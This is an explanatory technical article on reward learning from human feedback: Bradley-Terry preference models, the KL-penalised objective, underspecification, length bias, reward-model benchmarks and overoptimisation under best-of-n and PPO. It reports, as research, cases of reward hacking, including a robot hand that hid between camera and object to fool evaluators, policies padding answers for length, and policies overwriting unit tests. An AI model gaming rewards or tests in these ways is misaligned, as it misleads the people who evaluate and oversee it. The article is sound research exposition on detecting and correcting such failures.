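# Poor generalisation in learned reward models, and correcting its exploitation with further feedback

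## Learned rewards and the two sources of their errors

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a reward function gives the result a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The system's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In a video game, the situation is what is on the screen and the action is a joystick move. For a language model, the situation is the user's prompt and the action is a whole response.

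The training algorithm uses only the numerical reward it receives, but the developers care about the true reward, which is the score they would give if they could judge every behaviour correctly. Nobody can compute the true reward for most real tasks, so experiments use a stand-in for it, such as a game's built-in score. Any difference between the reward used in training and the true reward is called misspecification, and a capable policy tends to exploit it.

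Rewards written by hand are easy to misspecify. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a DeepMind essay, describes a simulated robot whose task was to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, so the robot flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A better formula would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the two blocks to line up, but such conditions are easy to leave out. For many everyday tasks, it is hard to know where to begin writing a reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg.

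People can usually recognise a good result even when they cannot define one, which is the reason for learning a reward instead of writing it. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's account of its work with DeepMind, compares the two approaches on a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. The robot learned to flip from about 900 judgements, which a person gave in under an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function, which worked but produced a clumsier flip.

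Reinforcement learning needs too much experience for a person to score everything the policy does (about 70 simulated hours for the backflip), so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the person's judgements and score the behaviour in the person's place. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people judged less than 1% of the policy's interactions with its environment. This makes the method practical, but it also means that nobody checked the reward model's scores for the rest.

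### From comparisons to scores

The training that Christiano and colleagues set up has three processes, which run at the same time and feed one another.

1. The policy acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total score that the reward model predicts.
2. The software picks pairs of short clips of this behaviour, one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair is thrown away.
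3. Supervised learning fits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, and the updated model goes back to the first process.

The contractors took three to five seconds to compare an average pair. The researchers asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because people gave comparisons much more consistently. On the simulated robots, predicting comparisons also worked much better than predicting scores, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much.

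Turning comparisons into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If the reward model gives behaviour A the score r(A) and behaviour B the score r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

For a clip from a game, r(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over its frames. If two clips have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If the scores differ by 1.1, the higher-scoring clip has a predicted 75% chance, and if they differ by 2.2, it has a 90% chance. The gap between two chess players' Elo ratings similarly gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

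Fitting the model means choosing the network's parameters to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible, or equivalently to minimise the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{rejected})$$

A pair with a score difference of 1.1 adds 0.29 to the loss if the person preferred the higher-scored clip, and 1.39 if they preferred the other. In the second case, fitting moves the two scores towards each other and then past each other. A verdict of "equal" counts as half a preference each way.

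The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and teams fix the scale by convention. Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled their rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant spread. They also assumed a 10% chance that the rater answered at random, because people make mistakes at some steady rate however obvious the answer is. This keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%, whereas the plain formula predicts near-certainty when the gap between scores is large enough.

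The loss sums over only the recorded comparisons. Behaviour that nobody has compared adds no term, so its score is whatever the network outputs after fitting those comparisons.

### The objective for language models

The same procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a standard way to train language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, with people choosing the best of four continuations or summaries. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) went back to comparing pairs, with the loss given above. In both papers, the reward model was a language model with a new final layer that outputs one number for a prompt and response.

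Both teams changed what the policy maximises. Write x for the prompt, y for the response, π for the policy in training and π_ref for the reference policy, which is the model as it stood before reinforcement learning began. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

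The first term is the expected score, which is the average score the reward model gives to the policy's responses. Alone, it would push the policy towards whatever scores highest. The second term subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. KL divergence measures how much the two policies' probabilities differ, by averaging the natural logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses. A response that is ten times as likely as under the reference policy incurs a penalty of 2.3β, so its score must be higher by at least that much to offset the penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy.

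Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It helps keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps responses close to those used to train the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep text coherent and on topic in tasks such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, because their raters judged only the style.

This remains the textbook form. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) present the same preference model and penalised objective, and they justify the penalty as a guard against the policy exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. The penalty grows with the policy's distance from the reference policy, whether the policy has improved or is exploiting the reward model, and it leaves the reward model's errors uncorrected.

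### Wrong judgements and poor generalisation

A learned reward can be wrong because the human judgements behind it were wrong. In the best-known case, from the 2017 experiments, people judged videos of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, where it appeared to grasp the object but had not touched it, and the evaluators approved. The reward model had learned their judgements well enough, but the video had misled them. OpenAI reports that the team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let the evaluators estimate depth.

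*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) lists many other ways for judgements to go wrong. Evaluators get tired, hurry because they are paid by the item, or share a bias. Some tasks are too hard for them. In one study the survey cites, people missed over half of the critical errors in summaries even with no time limit. Language models can also mislead evaluators, for instance by sounding confident when wrong.

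Comparisons can also misrepresent how much behaviours are worth, as an example in the same survey shows. Behaviour A is worth 1, and evaluators always recognise this. Behaviour B is worth 10, but evaluators recognise this only 40% of the time and otherwise rate it 0. Their average rating of B is 4, yet they choose A over B 60% of the time. A reward model that reproduces these choices exactly will score A higher.

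The other source of error is poor generalisation, which can happen, as Casper and colleagues put it, "even from correctly-labeled training data". Suppose that in every pair of summaries the evaluators saw, the longer one covered more of the original text, and they rightly preferred it. A reward model could fit these judgements by learning to score either coverage or length. If it learned to score length, it would give a high score to a long summary full of padding, which the evaluators would have marked down had they seen it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference between how well a model predicts preferences on its training data and on the responses of the optimised policy.

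Both errors let a policy get a high score without doing the task, and researchers use the terms exploitation and reward hacking for both. They differ in how an evaluator judges the resulting behaviour. A competent evaluator who compares the padded summary with an honest one picks the honest one, which gives the reward model the information it lacked. An evaluator who sees the hovering hand from the same camera approves it again, and every further comparison reinforces the error. More feedback can therefore correct poor generalisation, but wrong judgements first require better evidence, more time or better evaluators. The boundary is not perfectly sharp, since an evaluator who would catch an exploit in ten minutes may miss it in ten seconds, but surveys and textbooks treat the problems separately. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, lists annotators' biases and the failure to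 generalise to new prompts as separate limitations of RLHF.

A policy can also game a hand-written reward or a test suite. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reviews cases of this, such as policies overwriting the unit tests that check their code. This is a different failure because it involves no learned reward, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) accordingly classes test-suite exploitation and learned-reward exploitation as distinct mechanisms.

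### Further feedback as a correction

In early game experiments, policies learned to exploit reward models that had stopped receiving new judgements. This led to the idea of repairing a reward model with judgements on the behaviour that exploits it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) made this observation part of a research programme. A loophole in a reward model stays open if nobody updates the model while the policy trains on it. When people keep judging what the policy currently does, the reward model adapts to the situations the policy has reached, and the user can notice an exploit and mark it down.

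Further feedback should correct an exploit because the loss function heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. If the reward model scores an exploit 3 points above honest behaviour, it predicts that a person would prefer the honest behaviour only about 5% of the time. When a person does prefer it, that comparison adds about 3.05 to the loss, more than ten times as much as one where the model gave the person's choice a 75% probability. Refitting the reward model lowers the exploit's score, so training the policy on the new scores reinforces the exploit less. How far the correction spreads to similar exploits again depends on how the reward model generalises, and is not guaranteed.

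Leike and colleagues called the evidence from the games preliminary. They wrote that better reward models could in principle prevent this kind of exploitation, but that whether this would succeed in practice was arguably among the biggest open questions about the approach, and possibly its greatest weakness. They also pointed out that feedback on a policy's behaviour comes only after the behaviour has happened. For outcomes that would be unacceptable even once, they suggested using feedback on hypothetical behaviour instead.

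Two years later, Krakovna and colleagues give the shortest statement of the idea. They cite the hovering hand as a case of inaccurate human feedback, then add that a reward model can be misspecified for other reasons, "such as poor generalisation", and that additional feedback can correct a policy's attempts to exploit the inaccuracies. They offer no new experiment to support these claims, which rest on the earlier work with games and robots.

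Whether this correction is possible depends on when people give their judgements. Offline feedback is collected once, before anyone optimises the policy, while online feedback is collected during training and covers what the current policy does. Ziegler and colleagues tried both. In the offline version, people compared only text from the original language model. In the online version, people kept judging samples from the policy as it changed, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times during training.

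Other papers use "online" and "offline" differently. Stiennon and colleagues call their procedure offline because they sent comparisons to their labellers in large batches and retrained between batches. But some of the summaries in those batches came from the current policy, so by the definition above this was online feedback in slow rounds. In *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), "online" refers to fresh samples from the policy, which the training algorithm needs to compute the KL penalty. This requires no new human judgement, so a training run can be online in that sense with a reward model that stays frozen throughout.

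## Why a reward model that fits its data can be wrong elsewhere

For any finite set of judgements, many reward functions reproduce those judgements exactly but give different scores to behaviour that nobody has judged. Researchers call this underspecification, and it is a main reason reward models generalise poorly.

### Many reward functions fit the same judgements

To put the earlier example of the padded summary in numbers, suppose that every answer in a dataset has a quality q and a length l, both on a scale from 0 to 10, and that q always equals l. People compare the answers and choose by quality. Reward model A scores an answer as q, and reward model B scores it as 0.4q + 0.6l. Since q = l, the two models give every answer in the dataset the same score, so they predict every comparison with the same probability and have the same loss. Adding more comparisons between answers with q =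 l could never distinguish the two models.

A and B disagree on a padded answer with q = 2 and l = 10. A gives it a reward of 2, while B gives it 0.8 + 6 = 6.8. Both give 5 to a good answer with q = l = 5. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A predicts that a person would choose the padded answer over the good one 5% of the time, and B predicts 86%. Training a policy on B would therefore encourage padding.

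Any model of the form wq + (1 − w)l fits the data perfectly, and every one with w below 0.625 ranks the padded answer above the good one, like B. Which of these models training produces depends on factors such as the network's design, its random starting values and how easily it can compute each feature, and length is very easy to compute. A single comparison of the padded answer with the good one would add 1.95 to B's loss and only 0.05 to A's, so it would distinguish the two models, which thousands of the earlier comparisons cannot do.

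Some underspecification is harmless. *From Approximation to Emergence* proves that the constant a developer can add to every score may even differ from prompt to prompt. This does no damage in training because the policy only chooses between responses to the same prompt. But the difference between A and B varies from response to response, so it changes what the policy learns. In a less artificial example from the same book, a rater prefers a cautious answer to a medical question over a shorter one that omits a critical caveat. That choice doesn't show how much the rater values caution or brevity, or how they would compare two longer answers.

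### What held-out accuracy measures

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons that they kept out of its training data. The standard measure is accuracy, which *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines as the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, with a tie counting as half. Write P₀ for the distribution of responses that the judgements came from, and P_π for the distribution that policy π produces once it has been through training on reward model r. In this notation, the reward-model generalisation gap is

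$$\text{gap}(r, \pi) = \text{acc}_{P_0}(r) - \text{acc}_{P_\pi}(r)$$

Both A and B have perfect accuracy on the original data. On pairs that compare the padded answer with the good one, A still has perfect accuracy but B's falls to 0%, so the drop in accuracy is zero for A and 100 percentage points for B.

Held-out accuracy estimates only the first term. The held-out pairs are a random sample of the original data, so q equals l in them too, and A and B get identical results however large the test set is. Even if one pair in a thousand compared a padded answer with a good one, B would still be 99.9% accurate. But reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more frequent, so padding that is rare in the data could come to dominate what the policy writes.

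Liu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in statistical terms. Developers estimate the reward from data and then choose a policy to maximise that estimate, so the new responses depend on the estimate's errors. Liu and colleagues compare this with selective inference, where an analyst uses the data to decide which hypothesis to test and can no longer rely on the usual error rates. Developers can measure the second term of the gap only after optimising the policy, because the measurement requires fresh judgements on that policy's own responses.

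### Features that occur together

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced this failure under controlled conditions. They used simulated robot tasks with a known true reward, which let them generate error-free comparisons and then check the resulting policies. The three tasks were reaching a target with a robot arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm.

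For each task, the team trained an expert policy on the true reward, then replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones to produce behaviour ranging from skilled to very poor. They used the true reward to rank every pair among 324 recorded attempts, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They fitted a small neural network to these comparisons, tested it on 1,770 pairs from 60 other attempts, and trained a new policy on its scores for a million steps.

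| Task | Reward model's accuracy on test pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Reinforcement learning had successfully optimised the learned reward. In all three tasks, the policy trained on the learned reward had a higher total score under that reward than the policy trained on the true reward, even though the latter was much more successful at the task. For reaching, the totals were 45.0 and 3.4.

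The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. The reward model had correctly given folded arms low scores in the test data, but it had also learned a small positive weight on joint speed, because speed was slightly correlated with success in its training data. Spinning took the joint speeds so far beyond anything in the data that, even with a small weight, the speed term outweighed everything else in the score.

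In the feeding task, the error involved a feature that did matter. The reward model had learned to use the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and mouth instead of the distance between them. Nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front, so the signed difference tracked the true reward almost as well as the distance did. Once the spoon passes the mouth, however, the distance starts to grow again while the signed difference keeps changing in the same direction. The model therefore scored a spoon behind the person's head above a spoon in the mouth.

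Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on something that accompanies the cause of success in the data instead of on the cause itself. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this "reward confusion" when it happens in a reward model. The paper compares it with a known failure in the video game CoinRun, where the coin is always to the right, so agents can learn to run right instead of fetching the coin.

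One remedy is to remove irrelevant inputs. When Tien and colleagues removed joint angles and speeds from the reward model for the reaching task, the policy improved drastically, and the more of these inputs they left in, the worse it did. This did not help with the feeding task, where the reward model needed the feature it misinterpreted.

A reward model can also fail when it lacks a relevant input. In a separate feeding experiment, a policy trained with a reward model that could observe what happened to the food succeeded 97.3% of the time. Without that information, success fell to 4.0%, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy with the same restricted view still reached 99.0% when trained on the true reward, so the missing information was needed to learn the reward but not to do the task.

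### Behaviour missing from the data

Features can be told apart only if the data include cases where they differ, and the policy being trained often determines what the data include. When people judge the current policy's behaviour, a policy that improves quickly leaves few examples of poor behaviour for the reward model to learn from. The policy may still perform well. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) therefore also tested the finished reward model by freezing it and using it to train a new policy from random starting values.

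Their main environment was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with comparisons generated from the true reward. They kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the first policy trained between rounds of comparisons, from a total of 1 million steps to 8 million. Longer training improved the first policy but made new policies trained on the resulting reward model worse. They repeated reward learning ten times at each setting and trained five new policies on each reward model, so the pattern does not depend on a single run.

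They hypothesise that the reward model guided new policies poorly because the long runs had filled the dataset with clips of good running. A new policy runs badly at first, and the dataset had few clips of the transition from bad running to good. A result from Tien and colleagues fits this hypothesis. Their HalfCheetah data ranged from random to expert behaviour, and with 52,326 comparisons the learned reward correctly ranked the expert policy above the policy trained on that reward. The task is also unusually simple, since its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

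The error is easy to see in a smaller environment with two rooms joined by a doorway, where the true reward is for staying in the inside room. The first policy mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons included little data from the outside room, and the reward model's scores there were largely arbitrary. Sometimes one of those scores was higher than any score inside, and a new policy trained on that model pursued the false reward. New policies did substantially worse than the first policy almost as often as they did substantially better. Averaging five reward models removed these failures because their arbitrary errors partly cancelled.

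McKinney and colleagues caution that both environments are simple and that the effect of longer training did not appear in the two-room world. Their test still matters to anyone who wants to reuse a reward model, for example to train a larger policy. They argue that if the reward model works only for the policy trained alongside it, the method has learned a policy rather than a reward.

Coverage affects reward models for language too. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) trained reward models on several public preference datasets and tested them all on the distribution of one, UltraFeedback. It measured how well each training set covered the test comparisons and how large a score difference each model put between preferred and rejected responses. Models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF produced reasonably large differences, but their training sets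 had poor coverage, and they did worse than a model trained on SHP, which had the best coverage. Performance also depended on how strong a signal the models got from the comparisons they did have. The model trained on UltraFeedback itself was the most accurate because its score differences were much larger.

### Noisy labels, limited data and model capacity

Tien and colleagues found that random mistakes in the labels can damage a reward model in ways that test accuracy does not reveal, even though such mistakes should average out as comparisons accumulate. They simulated raters who chose according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, discounted the earlier part of each attempt, skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, or gave the wrong answer 10% of the time. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. For two of these raters, accuracy was at least as good as with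 perfect labels.

The team also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using EPIC, a distance that is zero when two rewards are equivalent on a chosen set of behaviour. In the feeding task, on the behaviour used for reward learning, the model trained on noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the model trained on clean ones (0.136 against 0.165). On the behaviour that policies produced during reinforcement learning, it was further away (0.164 against 0.130), so a developer who had only the original data would have picked the wrong model.

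More data helped on some tasks but not others. As the number of comparisons rose from 780 to 52,326, the success rate on the feeding task rose from 5.7% to 60.3%. On the reaching task, it rose only from 4.0% to 10.0%, and the policy's average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7 even as the reward model's test accuracy improved. The extra comparisons came from the same mixture of behaviour, so they made the reward model more precise about familiar cases but still included no examples of a robot spinning at high speed. With noisy labels, more comparisons seemed to make the policy worse, although the share of wrong labels stayed just under 3%.

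A larger network had a similar effect in one comparison, reducing the EPIC distance from 0.233 to 0.210 on the original behaviour but raising it from 0.598 to 0.707 on the policy's behaviour. In the scratching task, no change of this kind solved the problem, including more data, a larger network, perfect labels and fewer irrelevant inputs. Results improved drastically only when the team gave the reward model an extra input indicating whether a scratch had taken place. The existing inputs already contained all the necessary details, but the network had not learned to combine them.

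Tien and colleagues tried two remedies in the appendix. First, they trained a classifier to recognise behaviour unlike the original data and subtracted a penalty for it from the reward, but the policy learned to exploit the classifier too, and performance got worse. They then tried online feedback. In each of 50 rounds, they compared ten attempts by the latest policy with one another and with the old data, then updated both the reward model and the policy. Test error stayed very low, but the policy still performed poorly. They describe this as a preliminary exploration and do not isolate the reason, but it suggests that fresh comparisons do not repair every reward model.

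### Length bias in language models

The padding example has a close counterpart in real language data. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations in which a language model was made to write both better and worse replies. They trained the policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm then standard for language models, and measured length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

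| Dataset | Pairs in which the preferred answer was longer | Correlation of reward-model score with length | Average length before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 | 27% |

To get the last column, the researchers grouped answers by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and compared the scores before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, nearly all of the improvement disappeared, so the policy had raised its score almost entirely by writing longer answers.

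Length and preference were only loosely connected in these datasets, unlike the perfect match in the example of A and B. The reward models still relied on length, which was easier to learn than whatever else people cared about. Singhal and colleagues tracked the models' predictions during training and found that they were close to even on most pairs. Confident predictions tended to favour the longer answer, including most of the ones that were wrong.

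The team then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Against the starting model, the resulting policies won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three datasets, while ordinary PPO won 58%, 58% and 63%. Language models judged the comparisons, and they may favour longer answers. That cannot fully explain the results, because the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, despite being longer than those from the policies trained on the formula. Longer answers can also be more informative, so some of the preference for length may be legitimate.

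Balancing the training data, so that preferred answers were shorter as often as they were longer, had mixed results. On Stack, it removed the correlation between reward and length, and the new policy wrote shorter answers that beat ordinary PPO's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, which suggests it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Even when the data is balanced overall, a network can still use length in particular kinds of answer, or use another feature that correlates with length.

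Reward models built after the small ones of 2023 can still favour longer responses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compared reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its score by writing longer responses. With a 72-billion-parameter one, response length stayed much more stable, and the policy did better on a chat benchmark that corrects for style. Greater capacity helped here, unlike in several of the robot experiments, probably in part because a large language model has already learned a great deal about text in its earlier training, whereas the robot reward models had only the comparisons to learn from.

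### Whether benchmarks predict results in training

Held-out data from the original distribution cannot show how a reward model performs elsewhere, so researchers have built public benchmarks with a wider range of prompts and responses. RewardBench, released in 2024, was the first to be widely used. Later that year, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning.

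*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased requests from real users, and covers factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and three other areas. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

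The team checked the benchmark against two uses of a reward model. One was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Across 113 reward models, with 16 responses per prompt, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on other tasks, so the benchmark is useful for choosing a reward model for this purpose.

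Benchmark scores were a less reliable guide to results in reinforcement learning. The team used PPO to train the same starting policy with each of 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy at all. These reward models had started from a different language model than the policy, and a mismatch between the prompts used for the reward model and for PPO also did harm. Changing the strength of the KL penalty did not remove the problem, and other benchmarks showed the same difference between the two uses.

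The generalisation gap would explain this split. Best-of-16 sampling chooses among responses the starting policy already writes, while PPO changes the policy and can lead it to responses unlike any in the benchmark. The experiment does not prove that the gap is the cause, since a reward model built on a different language model differs in many ways at once. Malik and colleagues conclude that good accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and advise developers to copy a top reward model's training recipe instead of using the model itself.

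Benchmarks closer to the intended use seem to better predict how well trained policies perform. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained policies on 17 reward models. Scores on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results, while scores on the paper's own test of cultural knowledge explained over 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, found a smaller gain. Its ranking of reward models correlated at 0.37 with their ranking after PPO, against 0.03 and 0.14 for two earlier benchmarks.

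Another approach is to examine why a reward model gave its verdict. Some reward models are language models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. *R-Align* (2026) found that the accuracy of these verdicts correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with later training results. On one benchmark, also scoring the quality of the reasons raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.95. This addresses underspecification directly, because A and B give the same verdicts on the original data and differ only in their reasons. The approach depends on the written reasons reflecting how the model reached its verdict.

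The high correlations for all three improved tests come from the papers that proposed them, on tasks their researchers chose, so they need independent confirmation. Reward models also still have trouble with unfamiliar preferences. *RMGAP* (2026) tested 24 reward models on equally correct responses written in different styles to suit different tastes. The best model picked the better-suited of two responses 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

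Accuracy also counts every wrong ranking equally, a weakness that better test pairs would not fix. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that in reinforcement learning some errors harm the policy, others do no harm, and a few help. The paper weights each error by its likely effect on training. Across three families of language models, this weighted measure usually predicted results better than plain accuracy, though in some cases the correlation was still weak.

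## How optimisation finds the reward model's errors

A reward model's score for a response is the sum of the response's true reward v and the model's error ε:

$$s = v + \varepsilon$$

A response can score highly because it is good, because the reward model overrates it, or both. Choosing the highest-scoring response therefore selects for overrating as well as quality. This happens even if the reward model's errors average zero over all responses, because the response is not chosen at random.

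### A worked example with best-of-16

Best-of-n sampling is the simplest kind of optimisation to calculate. Suppose we sample 16 responses and keep the one with the highest reward model score, which is the sum of the true reward v and an error ε. If v and ε are independent and each has a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 16 standard normal draws is 1.77 on average, so the winner's expected score is 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. True reward and error contribute equally to the score, so the winner's expected true reward and expected error are each about 1.25.

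A perfect reward model would have picked a response with an expected true reward of 1.77. The imperfect one still improves on a random choice, but by only half as much as its scores suggest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for independent normal variables. If both have a mean of zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[v \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v) + \mathrm{Var}(\varepsilon)}$$

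If the error's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1, the fraction would fall from a half to a fifth. The winner of 16 would have an expected score of 3.95 but an expected true reward of only 0.79.

Under this rule, expected true reward always rises with the score. With the original equal variances, the best of 1,000 responses has an expected score of 4.58 and an expected true reward of 2.29, which is higher than that of the best of 16. Independent normal error reduces the gain from selection but never makes further selection harmful, so something else must explain overoptimisation.

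### What makes true reward fall

One cause is error that grows as true quality drops. Suppose 99% of a language model's responses are honest attempts whose true reward has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores them perfectly. The other 1% are padded answers with a true reward of −2, which the reward model scores at 5. If any of the n responses is padded, a padded one almost always scores highest.

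| Responses drawn (n) | Chance that a padded answer wins | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.05 | −0.02 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.25 | 1.21 |
| 100 | 63% | 4.09 | −0.35 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | −2.00 |

True reward rises at first, because having more honest responses to choose from outweighs the risk of drawing a padded one. It peaks at about n = 13 and then falls, while the reward model's score keeps rising. The reward model is wrong about only one response in a hundred, but choosing the highest-scoring response means choosing that one when it is drawn.

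The other cause is heavy-tailed error. A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve, as with the sizes of financial gains and losses. If errors have much heavier tails than true reward, a very high score probably comes from one enormous error and is almost no evidence of quality. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that as the minimum score for acceptance rises, the expected true reward of the accepted responses returns to the average for all responses. The proof assumes that errors are independent of true reward and that the shapes of the two distributions meet some conditions.

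Independent heavy-tailed error can therefore cancel the benefit of selection, but in the limit it does not push true reward below its starting point. True reward falls that far only when error is linked to low quality, as in the padding example.

Light-tailed error can also limit improvement if the reward model is noisier about some responses than others. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true reward is standard normal and the reward model makes errors only on responses with a true reward between −1 and 1. Those errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The model is right on average at every level of quality, but the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre responses with lucky errors. However strong the selection, the expected true reward cannot rise much above 1. (The paper gives its limit as 0, but working through the example gives 1, because the mediocre responses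 most likely to get extreme scores are those closest to 1.)

### Measuring the amount of optimisation

To compare different amounts of optimisation, researchers usually measure the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the standard formula is

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula comes from ranking all possible responses by score and giving each a position u between 0 and 1. The best of n draws lands at position u with density nuⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for a single draw. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of these densities over the winners, which is log n − (n − 1)/n regardless of the reward model's accuracy. It is about 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so it grows much more slowly than n.

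*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound, though many papers state it as an equality. It gives the example of a model with two equally likely outputs. The best-of-n policy can at most choose the better one every time, which gives a KL of log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when every individual response is so unlikely that the same one rarely appears twice among the n draws, as is typical of long answers from a language model.

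The square root of KL, written d, is often a more convenient measure. In the example with equal normal variances, the policy with the highest expected score for a given KL has an expected score of 2d and a true reward of d, both linear in d. With the same KL, a perfect reward model would give a true reward of 1.41d. If true reward in an experiment is not linear in d, the reward model's errors are probably not independent normal noise.

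### The gold-model experiments

Finding where true reward starts to fall requires many measurements, and human judgements are too expensive for this. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the true reward. OpenAI had trained this model on human judgements for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model.

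The team generated pairs of responses to the same prompts and had the gold model label the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each reward model, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO. They measured the results with the gold model, whose scores were not used in the optimisation.

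With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. The following curves fitted the gold score well, with a score of zero for the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. A larger a means faster initial improvement, and a larger b means the benefit wears off sooner.

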